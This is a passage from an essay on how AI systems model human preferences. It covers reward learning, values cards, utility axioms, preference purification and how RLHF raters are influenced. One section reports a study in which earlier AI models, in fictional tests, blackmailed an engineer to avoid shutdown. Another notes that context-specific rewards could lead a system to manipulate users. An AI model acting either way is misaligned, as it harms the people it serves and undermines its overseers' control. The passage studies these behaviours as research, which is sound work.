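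Their worked example comes from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), by Klingefjord and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the 2025 proposal. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The same person's view could enter a system in three formats:

| Format | What the system might record |
|---|---|
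| Preference | Advising her to keep the baby is better than advising an abortion |
| Plain text | "Follow Biblical teachings" |
| Attentional policy | Look for ways she could talk to trusted mentors who have more experience of life |

An attentional policy is a list of what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. The interviewer asks people what they would pay attention to in choosing the advice they prefer, and the method filters out anything that matters only as a means to something else. People who initially preferred opposite advice might find that they agree on some of these policies.

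The researchers write up the policies as "values cards", which participants then compare. Each comparison records a context and which of two cards the participant considers wiser in that context. The comparisons form a network called a moral graph, which an algorithm can search for the cards that people judge wisest. This method also uses comparisons, but participants compare reasons for an answer instead of the answers themselves.

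In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won. That is impressive for a question about abortion. It is evidence that people accept the procedure, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot that used the graph would give better advice. The method doesn't include the further step of using the winning values to produce or select answers. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

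### Values written as plain text

Edelman and colleagues object to the obvious alternative, writing down what matters and letting a language model interpret it, because they think plain text has too little structure to guide a system reliably. They imagine a chatbot instructed to be helpful to users, and a student who asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help her pass, refusing might help her learn, and explaining the ideas without the answers would do some of each. The instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or integrity, so the chatbot has to work this out again in every new situation and may do so inconsistently.

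The effects of repairs are also unpredictable. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice and its developers add "but be safe", the chatbot might start refusing all medical questions. And text can include slogans, which may express loyalty to a political side more than a considered value.

These criticisms are fair when applied to a short list of principles, but text can also include reasons. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. In it, Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules and tries to explain the rules it does set. The stated aim is for Claude to understand the considerations well enough to construct the rules itself. A document like this could explain why helping a student is different from doing her exam for her.

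The attentional policies are also written in ordinary language, so someone still has to decide who counts as a trusted mentor, just as someone has to decide what counts as helpful. The moral graph adds some structure, because it records which value people put first in a given context, and anyone can inspect that record. But it depends on a reader's understanding of the words as much as a constitution does.

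### From one value to another

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives a more precise account of how reasons could help in new cases. It starts from the fact that people care about many things without ever having had a chance to show it. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He doesn't need a record of how the cousin has behaved towards scorpions, because almost everyone values their health and a scorpion threatens it.

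In this account, much of what people value inherits its value from something else. Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu. The value of an outcome o to her is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects

Here r(o) is what o is worth in itself, and Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of x. Suppose that having flu is worth −10 to Miriam and not having it 0, and that she believes the vaccine lowers her risk from 20% to 8%. If being vaccinated has no value in itself, it is worth

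(0.08 × −10) − (0.20 × −10) = 1.2

The model now covers cases that Miriam has never faced. A mask that lowers her risk from 20% to 15% is worth 0.5 to her. If she turns out to be immune, the vaccine is worth nothing. A reward learner trained only on her choice might assign a reward of 1.2 to vaccination itself. It would then have no estimate of a mask's worth and would keep offering vaccines after she became immune.

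All these values are on one scale, so a model can include reasons and still be thin in structure. The formula also shows that a numerical model can represent some of what a ranking leaves out.

But the method covers only one kind of reason, that something is a means to an end, and those reasons eventually run out. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's remark that a man who exercises for his health, and wants health because sickness is painful, can't say why he hates pain. The method also needs some correct values to start from. If Miriam had the vaccine only because her employer required it, for example, she may have no interest in a mask. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that people can also value something because of a false belief. If a man smokes only because he thinks it is harmless, the formula explains why he wants cigarettes, but it doesn't settle whether a system should help him get them.

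### What systems learn from choices alone

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what language models infer when a person's choices fit two explanations. In one scenario, a user is comparing AI tools for reviewing contracts. In every choice the model sees, the user picks a tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its user over one that corrects its past errors and always works the same way. The test then swaps the styles, and the model must predict whether the user would prefer a tool that avoids harm but never adapts or one that corrects its errors and adapts.

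The first answer follows the value, and the second follows the style. The benchmark pairs eleven values, including justice, tradition and benevolence, with twenty matters of style that people had rated as fairly superficial. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 each answered about 12,000 questions:

| Instructions to the model | Share of answers that followed the value |
|---|---|
| Predict the user's choice | 30% |
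| Reason step by step before answering | 25% |
| Go by the underlying value | 33% |

With the plain instructions, the best model followed the value 40% of the time and the worst 23%, both below the 50% that guessing would give. Showing a model 40 examples instead of 5 made no real difference, as expected when every example fits both explanations. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

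A user who simply likes tools that adapt would have made the same choices, so the other answers aren't necessarily mistakes. The benchmark therefore shows which explanation models assume when the choices fit more than one. Human volunteers predicted the user's choice 91% of the time, but their task was easier because the researchers told them which value the user preferred and didn't swap the styles. Their results don't show how people would do on the main test. Newer models may behave differently, and real preference data would rarely link a value to a style so perfectly.

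Still, the result supports the objection to thin models. The systems matched values to options accurately when Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which values the options expressed, but they had difficulty inferring the value from the user's choices. A record of choices often leaves that value out. An extra sentence from the user, such as "I chose this tool because it avoids harming people", would have removed the ambiguity.

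### Training on reasons

The best evidence that reasons carry over comes from training an AI system to behave well. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes acted badly, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each one misbehaved:

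| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with the right action and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

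A token is a word or part of a word. Every example in the second row showed an assistant resisting a temptation very similar to those in the test, but this helped only a little. Adding explanations helped much more. The last row is the most surprising because the AI in that material faced no temptation and only gave thoughtful advice to a person who did. The model trained on that material also did best overall on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, whereas training on cases like the test can improve the test score without improving much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such cases, almost never used blackmail. But in situations far from those cases, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include them.

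The study also gives a small example of a thin score failing in a new setting. The researchers tried selecting training examples by the scores from their preference model for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This worked even worse than having a language model check that the assistant had resisted the temptation. They think the preference model poorly captured how an AI should behave in such situations.

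The experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of reasons. To get fuller explanations, the researchers told the model that wrote the examples to value things like openness and respect for rules, so its answers may have differed in other ways too. For the advice, Claude also rewrote each answer to fit its constitution. This step greatly reduced misbehaviour, which was 19% without it, but it may have improved the advice as well as the explanation. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work, and they think combining principles with demonstrations is probably best.

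The study concerns reasons for an AI's conduct that its developers chose and wrote down. A preference model needs a person's own reasons, which are harder to obtain. The study is still good evidence that two sets of examples with the same right actions can teach a system different things if only one set includes the reasons. It also weakens the case against plain text, since the material that worked best was text that Claude had rewritten to match another text.

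### Replies on behalf of thin models

Defenders of thin models can reply that a simple model is easier to learn and check. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this argument. They note that a complete list of someone's preferences between possible futures would be enormous and give almost no guidance in a new situation. Reward functions, they say, are useful partly because they are compact. They also accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values against each other.

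But a thick model can be smaller than a thin one. Suppose ten answers can each appear in four contexts. A thin model with a separate reward for each answer in each context needs 40 numbers. If an answer is equally kind or honest in every context, a thick model with five such values needs five scores for each answer and five weights for each context, or 70 numbers. With 100 contexts, the thin model needs 1,000 numbers and the thick model only 550.

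The thick model's numbers are harder to check, though. An engineer can test a reward function by seeing whether it predicts choices she left out of the training data. To test whether someone chose an answer for its kindness, she needs evidence about their reasons, and people's reports of their own reasons are unreliable. Wu cites experiments in which people gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. A model that treats stated reasons as accurate would have learned from those explanations too.

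Another reply is that a complex calculation can still produce a single score. A large neural network could evaluate whether an answer is cruel, whether it is true, and how much each matters here, then combine these judgments into one reward. This is quite plausible, so a scalar reward need not come from a crude view of value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a lot of merit in treating a utility function as a summary of separate judgments, but they object that it still assumes people can always weigh their values against each other, and that it doesn't show why people made a particular trade-off.

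The experiments also suggest that more capacity doesn't supply information missing from the choices. A network may represent both salt and sweetness perfectly, but if its data are the two women's choices, it can't tell which one matters to whom. The language models in the contract example could recognise the relevant values but still relied on style. Better data, such as comparisons that vary one feature at a time, might supply the missing information, and an engineer could use those data to fit a thin model too. If the first woman also chose between salted and unsalted crisps, the system could learn whether salt matters to her without her giving a reason.

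A thick model involves more assumptions about people than a thin one, so it can be wrong in more ways. This is the most awkward reply for critics of thin models. Like the Boltzmann rule, the three-stage account of how people evaluate, weigh and decide may not match what they really do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim that people go through the stages every time. Habit can replace them, and some psychologists doubt that reasons usually cause actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even then, reasons can justify an action after the fact, and a system meant to act on justified grounds could use them.

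That may be a good defence, but it escapes the dilemma in the same way as a thin model whose users admit that it misdescribes people. The model then rests on a claim about which reasons ought to guide a system. Edelman and colleagues openly take a stance of this kind on what can count as a value, so people can see the stance and argue with it. The woman who is cutting down on salt can read "chooses fruit to avoid salt" and confirm it, or explain that her doctor has since changed his advice, which she couldn't do if she were shown only a gap of 1.

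The same stance fits the other woman less well. She chooses fruit because she likes sweet things, and Edelman and colleagues list tastes among the signals that a thick model should distinguish from values. A shopping system still has to learn her tastes. There may be no deeper reason behind them, and a ranking could be most of what there is to learn for choosing her snacks.

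## Using the model as a standard that preferences should meet

An engineer can concede that a thin preference model misdescribes people but still use it as a standard that their preferences should meet. On this defence, a person's preferences should fit on one consistent scale, and the system should treat choices that don't fit as errors to correct. The defence rejects the dilemma's second premise by allowing the system to pursue something other than what the person values now, as long as she would value it if she were consistent.

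### The case for correcting people

The best-known standard of this kind is expected utility theory. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated four axioms for preferences between gambles. A person can rank any two gambles (completeness). If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C (transitivity). Her preferences change gradually as the odds change (continuity). If she prefers A to B, she still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead (independence). Anyone who meets all four axioms acts as if she were maximising the average of a single number, her utility. An engineer who accepts the axioms can therefore derive the single number instead of assuming it.

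The defence is persuasive because people often accept the axioms they break. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann and colleagues cite studies in which people chose intransitively although they fully agreed with transitivity as a principle. Because this happens most when there are many options and the situation keeps changing, Rodemann and colleagues attribute it to people losing track. A system that copied such choices would reproduce people's confusion and fail to serve their interests.

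The statistician Leonard Savage caught himself in an error of this kind. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, retell the story. The economist Maurice Allais had given Savage two choices, one between Gambles 1 and 2 and the other between Gambles 3 and 4. Written as a lottery with 100 tickets, they look like this:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
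|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Like many people, Savage first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. No utility function u allows both. The first preference requires

0.11 · u($500,000) > 0.10 · u($2,500,000) + 0.01 · u($0)

and the second requires the reverse. Savage had not seen the gambles laid out by ticket. Once he did, he noticed that the two gambles in each choice differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and differ there in the same way both times. He concluded that the other 89 tickets should make no difference, and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

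Rodemann and colleagues also offer some experimental evidence for following a stated standard. They compared two methods of picking words from the output of GPT-2 XL, an old language model. The first method scored higher on resemblance to human writing (87 to 83), and the second scored higher on coherence and variety (90 to 82). Human judges preferred the second method's text 66% of the time for coherence and 59% for fluency, so the method that better imitated human writing produced text that people liked less. But coherence and variety in prose are very different from axioms about preferences, and the judges' verdicts are themselves observed preferences, the kind of evidence that Rodemann and colleagues distrust.

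The defence also covers only half of a thin model, because the axioms support the reward function but can't support the Boltzmann choice rule. Nobody thinks that a person ought to pick the worse of two options 27% of the time when their rewards differ by 1. The choice rule is a claim about how people fall short of the standard, so an engineer who uses it to infer utilities from imperfect choices has to defend it as an accurate description of how people choose.

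### Three ways to repair a cycle

Suppose the woman with crisps and fruit in her kitchen also buys nuts. When asked about one pair at a time, she picks crisps over fruit, fruit over nuts, and nuts over crisps. If she would pay 10p for each swap she prefers, a trader could move her from fruit to crisps, crisps to nuts, and nuts back to fruit. She would then have the snack she started with and 30p less. This is a money pump, the standard argument that preferences should be transitive.

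There are eight ways to answer three such questions. Six of them fit a ranking and two are cycles, and transitivity rules out only the cycles. Since reversing any one of her answers restores a ranking, the axiom is compatible with three different diagnoses:

| Answer treated as the mistake | Ranking that remains | What a system would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Crisps over fruit | Fruit, nuts, crisps | Fruit |
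| Fruit over nuts | Nuts, crisps, fruit | Nuts |
| Nuts over crisps | Crisps, fruit, nuts | Crisps |

Rodemann and colleagues recommend a way of asking questions that never produces a cycle. After each answer, the system works out what follows by transitivity and skips those pairs, so it can rank ten options with 22 well-chosen questions instead of asking about all 45 pairs. With the three snacks, though, the result depends on which questions the system asks first. If it asks about crisps and fruit, then fruit and nuts, it infers that she prefers crisps to nuts and puts crisps first. If it asks about fruit and nuts, then nuts and crisps, it puts fruit first. Either way, it skips the question that would have revealed the cycle. If one of her first two answers was a slip, the method builds the slip into the ranking.

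Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to cyclic preferences produces a transitive ranking, but it can overrule more of a person's usual choices than necessary. Suppose someone picks crisps over fruit 90% of the time, fruit over nuts 70% of the time, and nuts over crisps 60% of the time. Reversing only the weakest preference, nuts over crisps, would give the ranking crisps, fruit, nuts. With equal numbers of each comparison, however, the model ranks the snacks by their share of wins, which is 65% for crisps, 45% for nuts and 40% for fruit. This ranking also reverses the preference for fruit over nuts. Both rankings are transitive, so transitivity gives no reason to prefer either.

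She might also deny that there is a cycle. If crisps seem like a treat next to fruit but a poor substitute next to nuts, then "crisps instead of fruit" and "crisps instead of nuts" are different options to her. Infante and colleagues cite the economist Michael Bacharach, who argued that whether someone has violated a principle of rationality depends on how the theorist divides up the world. Someone has to decide which differences between menus matter before the axiom can rule out anything, because no behaviour is intransitive if every difference counts, while Sen's polite dinner guest, who takes a smaller apple when a larger one is on offer, is irrational if none does.

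### Whether preferences have to be complete

Transitivity is the easiest axiom to defend, but representing preferences with a single number also requires completeness. Incomplete preferences can be money-pumped too. Suppose someone can't rank a legal career against a musical one, though she would rather be a lawyer with a raise than without one. If she starts with the raise, she might agree to swap law for music, since she has no preference against it, and later to swap music for law without the raise. She then has a job she likes less than the one she started with. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) uses an argument of this kind to defend completeness, and then relies on completeness to defend the other three axioms.

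Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the argument fails. They draw on Elliott Thornley's reply that she can avoid the money pump by refusing any offer that is worse than something she has already turned down. She would then stay with music, because she already gave up law with the raise. Petersen (2023) turned this into a formal rule for choosing and argued that it protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

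The rule makes her present choice depend on her past ones, whereas Gustafsson assumes that a rational choice depends only on what lies ahead. That assumption has some appeal because it explains why we tell people to ignore money they have already spent. But remembering what she gave up does her no harm and keeps her from losing a raise, so it is hard to see why it would be irrational.

Many decision theorists require only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without contradicting herself, which is weaker than requiring completeness. This still rules out the cycle of snacks but lets her leave the two careers unranked. An engineer who wants the axioms to justify a single number needs completeness, which is more doubtful.

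Meeting the full standard may also be impractical. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Camara (2022) that for a large class of utility functions, computing choices that satisfy the axioms would take unreasonably long. People with such utility functions can approximate the best choice and sometimes break the axioms, or they can obey the axioms but give up even roughly pursuing what they want. Most people would sensibly prefer the first option.

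### Consistent preferences can still be bad

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe expected utility theory as a theory of how to satisfy preferences, not of where preferences should come from or which ones are acceptable. All four of its axioms can be satisfied by a woman who eats crisps every evening and would give up anything to keep doing so, or by a rater who scores every cruel answer above every kind one.

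The engineer can answer that she only wants the axioms to correct the form of people's preferences, while the people supply the content. This works well enough for someone with one isolated slip. It fails for the person whose preferences among snacks form a cycle, because each way of correcting the form gives a different answer about which snack that person wants most.

### Deciding which choices are mistakes

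Economists met this problem when psychologists showed how inconsistent people's choices are. Welfare economists had judged policies by whether people get what they prefer, and they needed a replacement for preferences that change with the wording of a question. Many behavioural economists settled on what Hausman calls preference purification, which is very close to what the engineer proposes. They try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to think and perfect self-control, and they count the satisfaction of those preferences as her welfare.

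Infante and colleagues object that inconsistent preferences show that something is wrong, but not which preference is mistaken. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had first received the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Being told that you already own a mug is a poor reason to more than double its value, but that doesn't establish whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another experiment, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Whatever the delivery time, they were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than just after lunch. The time of day when they chose is a bad reason to want a different snack next week, but that doesn't establish whether the mistake was choosing an apple after lunch or a Mars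 bar in the late afternoon.

One method of purification closely resembles reward learning with a better choice rule. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They fit a model that includes loss aversion and distorted probabilities, then replace the estimates of those two biases with the values that expected utility theory requires, and use the corrected model to choose for the patient. In the mug example, this method would attribute the extra $4 to loss aversion and so favour the figure of $3.12. This treats attachment to one's possessions as an error, which may be right for coffee mugs but is much less obviously right for a family home.

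Infante and colleagues suspect that purification depends on picturing the mind as a perfectly rational agent inside a shell of faulty psychology. To test this, they imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is nearer the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on attention, knowledge, intelligence or willpower. SuperReasoner knows exactly how cake would affect his pleasure and fruit his health. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is nearer the front. If rationality required him to rank them anyway, he would have to invent a ranking, which would not be evidence of what Joe had wanted all along.

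They accept that some choices are plain mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, people who pay more have chosen badly, because the options can be ranked objectively by price. A rater who prefers the answer with the wrong date has also made a mistake by an objective standard, but there is no such standard for ranking cake and fruit.

Defenders of purification don't accept the picture of an inner agent in a shell. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural from structural rationality, and argues that structural rationality can explain purified preferences without an inner agent. Philosophers usually understand structural rationality as a matter of whether a person's attitudes fit together, however she arrived at them. This suits the engineer's defence, since the axioms are conditions on how preferences fit together, and it removes the objection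 about psychology. But the three rankings of snacks all fit together, so structure alone can't identify the mistaken answer.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without hidden preferences. Their criterion ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They prove that such rankings never form a cycle. The snack example shows why, because the woman has to take something when she is offered all three at once. If she takes crisps, she has chosen crisps with nuts available, so nuts no longer rank above crisps, and crisps are the best choice from the three. Her own choice breaks the cycle, so nobody has to overrule her.

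However, the criterion often gives no ranking. If she takes crisps on most evenings and fruit on the others, neither ranks above the other. Taken literally, the criterion also gives no ranking for a rater who picks the better answer 99 times out of 100. To get more rankings, Bernheim and Rangel set aside suspect choices, in which the person misunderstood the options. They look for evidence of the misunderstanding outside the choices themselves. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left and step into traffic coming from the right. They define a mistake as a suspect choice that conflicts with choices that aren't suspect.

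By that definition, the woman's choice of crisps on tired evenings is probably not a mistake, because she still knows what is in her cupboard. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of what a person is choosing, so a snack when hungry and a snack when full are different options. If tiredness works the same way, choosing crisps when tired and fruit when rested involves no conflict. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that other analysts may distinguish differently between what a person chooses and the conditions under which they choose it.

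They also explain why two shortcuts fail. Suppose that on Sunday she plans to have fruit on Friday, and on Friday she takes crisps. An engineer could ask her which choice should count, but if he asks on Sunday, her answer is another Sunday choice, and he would need a further question to decide whether that one should count. He could instead keep the choices that are consistent with one another and discard the rest. But any choice is consistent on its own, and the Sunday choices are consistent with one another, as are the Friday ones. Bernheim has continued to defend behavioural welfare economics against Sugden's criticisms, most directly in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021), but the framework he developed with Rangel already relies on evidence from outside the choices to identify the errors.

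### Changing how people answer

If correcting people's choices afterwards is difficult, an engineer might instead try to get choices that already fit the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. They taught everyone the rewards in the delivery van game, then tried to make people compare routes by partial return, the reward collected along the way, or by regret, the shortfall from the best course.

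In the first experiment, the screen displayed each route's partial return or regret, without any instruction to use it. In the second, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised choosing by it, and received corrections. The third changed only the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. A follow-up to the second experiment trained people on the van and then had them compare routes in a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards. The percentages are the shares of answers that matched the intended rule, without and with the intervention:

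| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39–43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

People are fairly easy to influence. All the partial-return groups shifted by a statistically significant amount, but the regret groups did so only in the first two rows. Training in regret did not carry over to the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, because people trained in regret found it harder to stay focused and felt less able to work out the quantity than people trained in partial return. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already leaned towards regret.

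Rewording a question can be an imprecise way to change people's answers. In a variant of the game with random teleports, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people count luck as well as good decisions. Instead, it significantly shifted their answers towards the regret model, which ignores luck.

These results come from only nine or ten people per group. Each person gave about 50 answers, and the significance tests count answers rather than people, so they make the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. The experiment that showed people the quantities is larger and more convincing, but it isn't a practical method, because an engineer who could calculate those quantities would already know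 the reward function.

Fitting the model better did not always produce a better reward function, either. People trained to use partial return followed it closely, yet the rewards learned from their answers led to good driving less often than those from untrained people. This is probably because partial return can't identify the goal unless some comparisons include a route that ends early, and this set had too few. Results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons with such routes. In the new game, training people to use regret didn't change how closely they followed it, but the learned rewards led to good driving more often. An engineer who checks only whether raters fit the model could therefore easily misjudge the reward.

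### Better measurement or more obedient raters

An optician learns more about a patient's eyes by asking which lens makes the letters sharper than by asking which lens he likes, and nobody would call her question manipulative. Asking raters which path has better immediate outcomes can also be innocent. A rater can truthfully answer that a car speeding towards a wall has done well so far, even if he would not prefer that path overall. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting answers to questions about both partial return and regret, because each kind provides information the other leaves out. For example, we can learn from answers about partial return that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from answers about regret that buying the ticket was a bad idea.

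The engineer would be wrong to keep calling such answers the rater's preferences. After the training experiment, people rated how often they had agreed with the rule they were taught, from 1 for never to 7 for always. The average was 6.3 among people taught regret and 4.2 among people taught partial return, so the partial return group had learned to apply a rule they agreed with only some of the time. Their answers fit the partial return model because they were following instructions, so the fit is no evidence that the model describes how they judge routes.

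One defence of the method is that every way of asking influences the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite findings that people often change their answers when they believe they are training a system, and sometimes override their own judgment to teach it the norms they think it should have. Raters asked only "Which do you prefer?" have to guess what the question is for. Telling them its purpose can make their answers more comparable and easier to interpret.

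The researchers could study this influence safely because they had assigned the rewards themselves, so they could check whether the van drove well by a standard that the training didn't affect. No such check exists for advice to a grieving user. Suppose that a company trained its raters to trade kindness against honesty at a fixed rate. Their answers would fit a single number very well, and raters who had been torn between the two would no longer appear so. But the rate in the fitted reward function would be the company's. It may be a good rate, and a company is entitled to set rules for its own chatbot, but it should defend the rule openly and not present it as a discovery about people.

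The woman in the kitchen would probably also give more consistent answers if she were asked each evening which snack reflects better decision-making. She might well pick fruit even when she is tired. A Boltzmann rule would fit those answers closely, with a high β and hardly any errors. The answers would show which choice she considers prudent, but they would not by themselves justify putting that judgement ahead of her wish for crisps.

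## Justifying the model by its limited use

A system can suggest train tickets without representing what a passenger wants from life. An engineer can admit that a thin preference model misdescribes people, without claiming that they ought to fit it, and still use it for a limited task. This defence rejects the dilemma's second premise, that a system should pursue a learned reward only if the reward represents what the person values. The engineer then has to show that the task is as limited as she says and will stay that way.

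### Tasks with an agreed rate of exchange

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject reward functions as a general account of human values, but accept them in narrow contexts that involve no sharp practical or moral dilemma, such as buying groceries, planning travel and solving maths homework. In these contexts, people usually know how to weigh quality against cost, or time against comfort, so one scale can represent their preferences. The reward function must apply only to the context in which people gave their judgments, and the system that maximises it must be a tool with local effects. Such a tool could still cause harm if its reward were badly learned, but it would not reliably cause unintended effects beyond its task.

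Suppose a man has to get from Leeds to London for a meeting, and his past bookings imply that he would pay £20 to save an hour. A ticket's reward is then minus its price, minus £20 for each hour of travel. The last column shows what happens if the system wrongly estimates £40 an hour:

| Ticket | Price | Hours | Reward at £20 an hour | Reward at £40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast train | £80 | 2 | −120 | −160 |
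| Slow train | £45 | 3 | −105 | −165 |
| Coach | £20 | 5.5 | −130 | −240 |

The slow train has the highest reward at any hourly rate between £10 and £35, so the estimate can be quite wrong without changing the choice. If the estimate is £40, the system mistakenly suggests the fast train, which would leave him £15 worse off, but he can see the ticket before he pays.

Later his mother, who lives in London, falls ill, and he lets the system plan his weekends. A return trip on the slow train costs £90 and takes six hours, so its reward is −210, while staying at home scores 0. The reward function ranks every journey below staying at home. When he made his earlier bookings, he was only choosing between tickets for trips he had already decided on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say such judgments are about goodness of a kind, such as how good something is as a ticket or as an answer to a prompt, and they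 doubt that reward functions fitted to them will generalise to other contexts. The engineer could add a reward for each visit, but its size would have to reflect how much rest, money and progress at work he would give up to be with his mother. He may have no settled answer to that, in which case the task no longer meets the condition that made a single number acceptable.

The subject of a task is a poor guide to whether it qualifies. Groceries are on the list, but some grocery tasks don't qualify, as the woman with crisps and fruit in her kitchen shows. A system that finds the cheapest shop for the snacks she has chosen deals with price and quality, which she readily puts on one scale. But if the system decides whether there will be any crisps in the house when she comes home tired, it is settling a conflict between what she wants at different times.

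Harder optimisation can make the model fail even in the ticket example. A search through ten thousand routes might turn up a £12 night coach that takes four and a half hours, including a wait at a closed service station at 3 a.m. Its reward is −102, which beats the slow train's −105, because the formula leaves out sleep and safety. The three ordinary tickets hardly differed in sleep or safety, so the omission did no harm until the search got wider. The man would reject the coach if he saw it in time, but if he let the system book automatically and didn't look at the ticket until the night of the trip, it would be too late.

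An engineer who wants a wider scope could fit a separate reward function for each context and let users switch between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may be adequate for bounded systems, but warn that it can reward a system for manipulating the context. If trips score higher in holiday mode than in work mode, a system that maximises total reward can increase it by persuading the man to switch to holiday mode. They would instead train a general-purpose assistant on people's standards for good assistance. A good assistant would not assume that the man's rate for train journeys applies to seeing his mother, and it would leave hard choices to him.

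### What the raters contribute

People who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge something like which response follows the instructions better, and seldom report what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in practice teaches standards such as helpfulness, and that the ratings are only data about those standards. On this view, the raters' own values matter less, but it is still unclear whose standards the system is learning. The answer depends on which of Coyne's three models of annotation (extension, evidence or authority) is used.

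Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. The OpenAI researchers who trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft threshold for hiring raters. If a rater disagrees with the designers about a case, the designers have no reason to keep her judgment over their own.

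When designers treat a rater's answer as evidence, it gives them a reason to change their minds about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or about what a community believes or prefers.

If the raters have authority, the designers should follow their verdict because of who the raters are, even if no independent standard makes it correct. A lone contractor doesn't have this authority. Coyne thinks that a random or representative group could have it, as a "mini-legislature", if the designers consent to be bound by its verdict.

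| Role | What a high score should mean | Example of a suitable question |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers would choose this answer | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | The answer is correct | Is this the right dose? |
| Evidence about a community | The community would accept the answer | Is it offensive to repeat these song lyrics? |
| Authority | A fair procedure chose this answer | Should the chatbot take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? |

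A preference model has to describe the people whose views it is meant to reveal only when it is used to provide evidence, and it has to describe what they value only when that evidence is about a community. An engineer who wants to learn from votes how much a community minds certain lyrics needs a reasonably accurate account of how minding them affects voting, so all the objections to the Boltzmann rule apply. Evidence about facts requires only the weaker assumption that raters are right more often than not and don't all make the same mistakes.

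With extension, the reward function only has to predict what the designers would say. Friedman's test of accurate prediction is fair here, because the designers can check the predictions by reading a sample of answers. They do, however, need a right to decide. Coyne bases this right on a company's ownership of its product and its interest in how the product talks to users. That is a good reason to let the company choose the chatbot's tone, but a much weaker reason to let it settle political controversies.

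If raters have the authority to decide how the system should behave, the Bradley–Terry formula serves as a voting rule, and its users have to defend it as fair. They also need to recruit a representative sample of raters and commit to following the result. The question should make clear what the raters are deciding, for instance by asking whether the system should be able to produce an answer at all.

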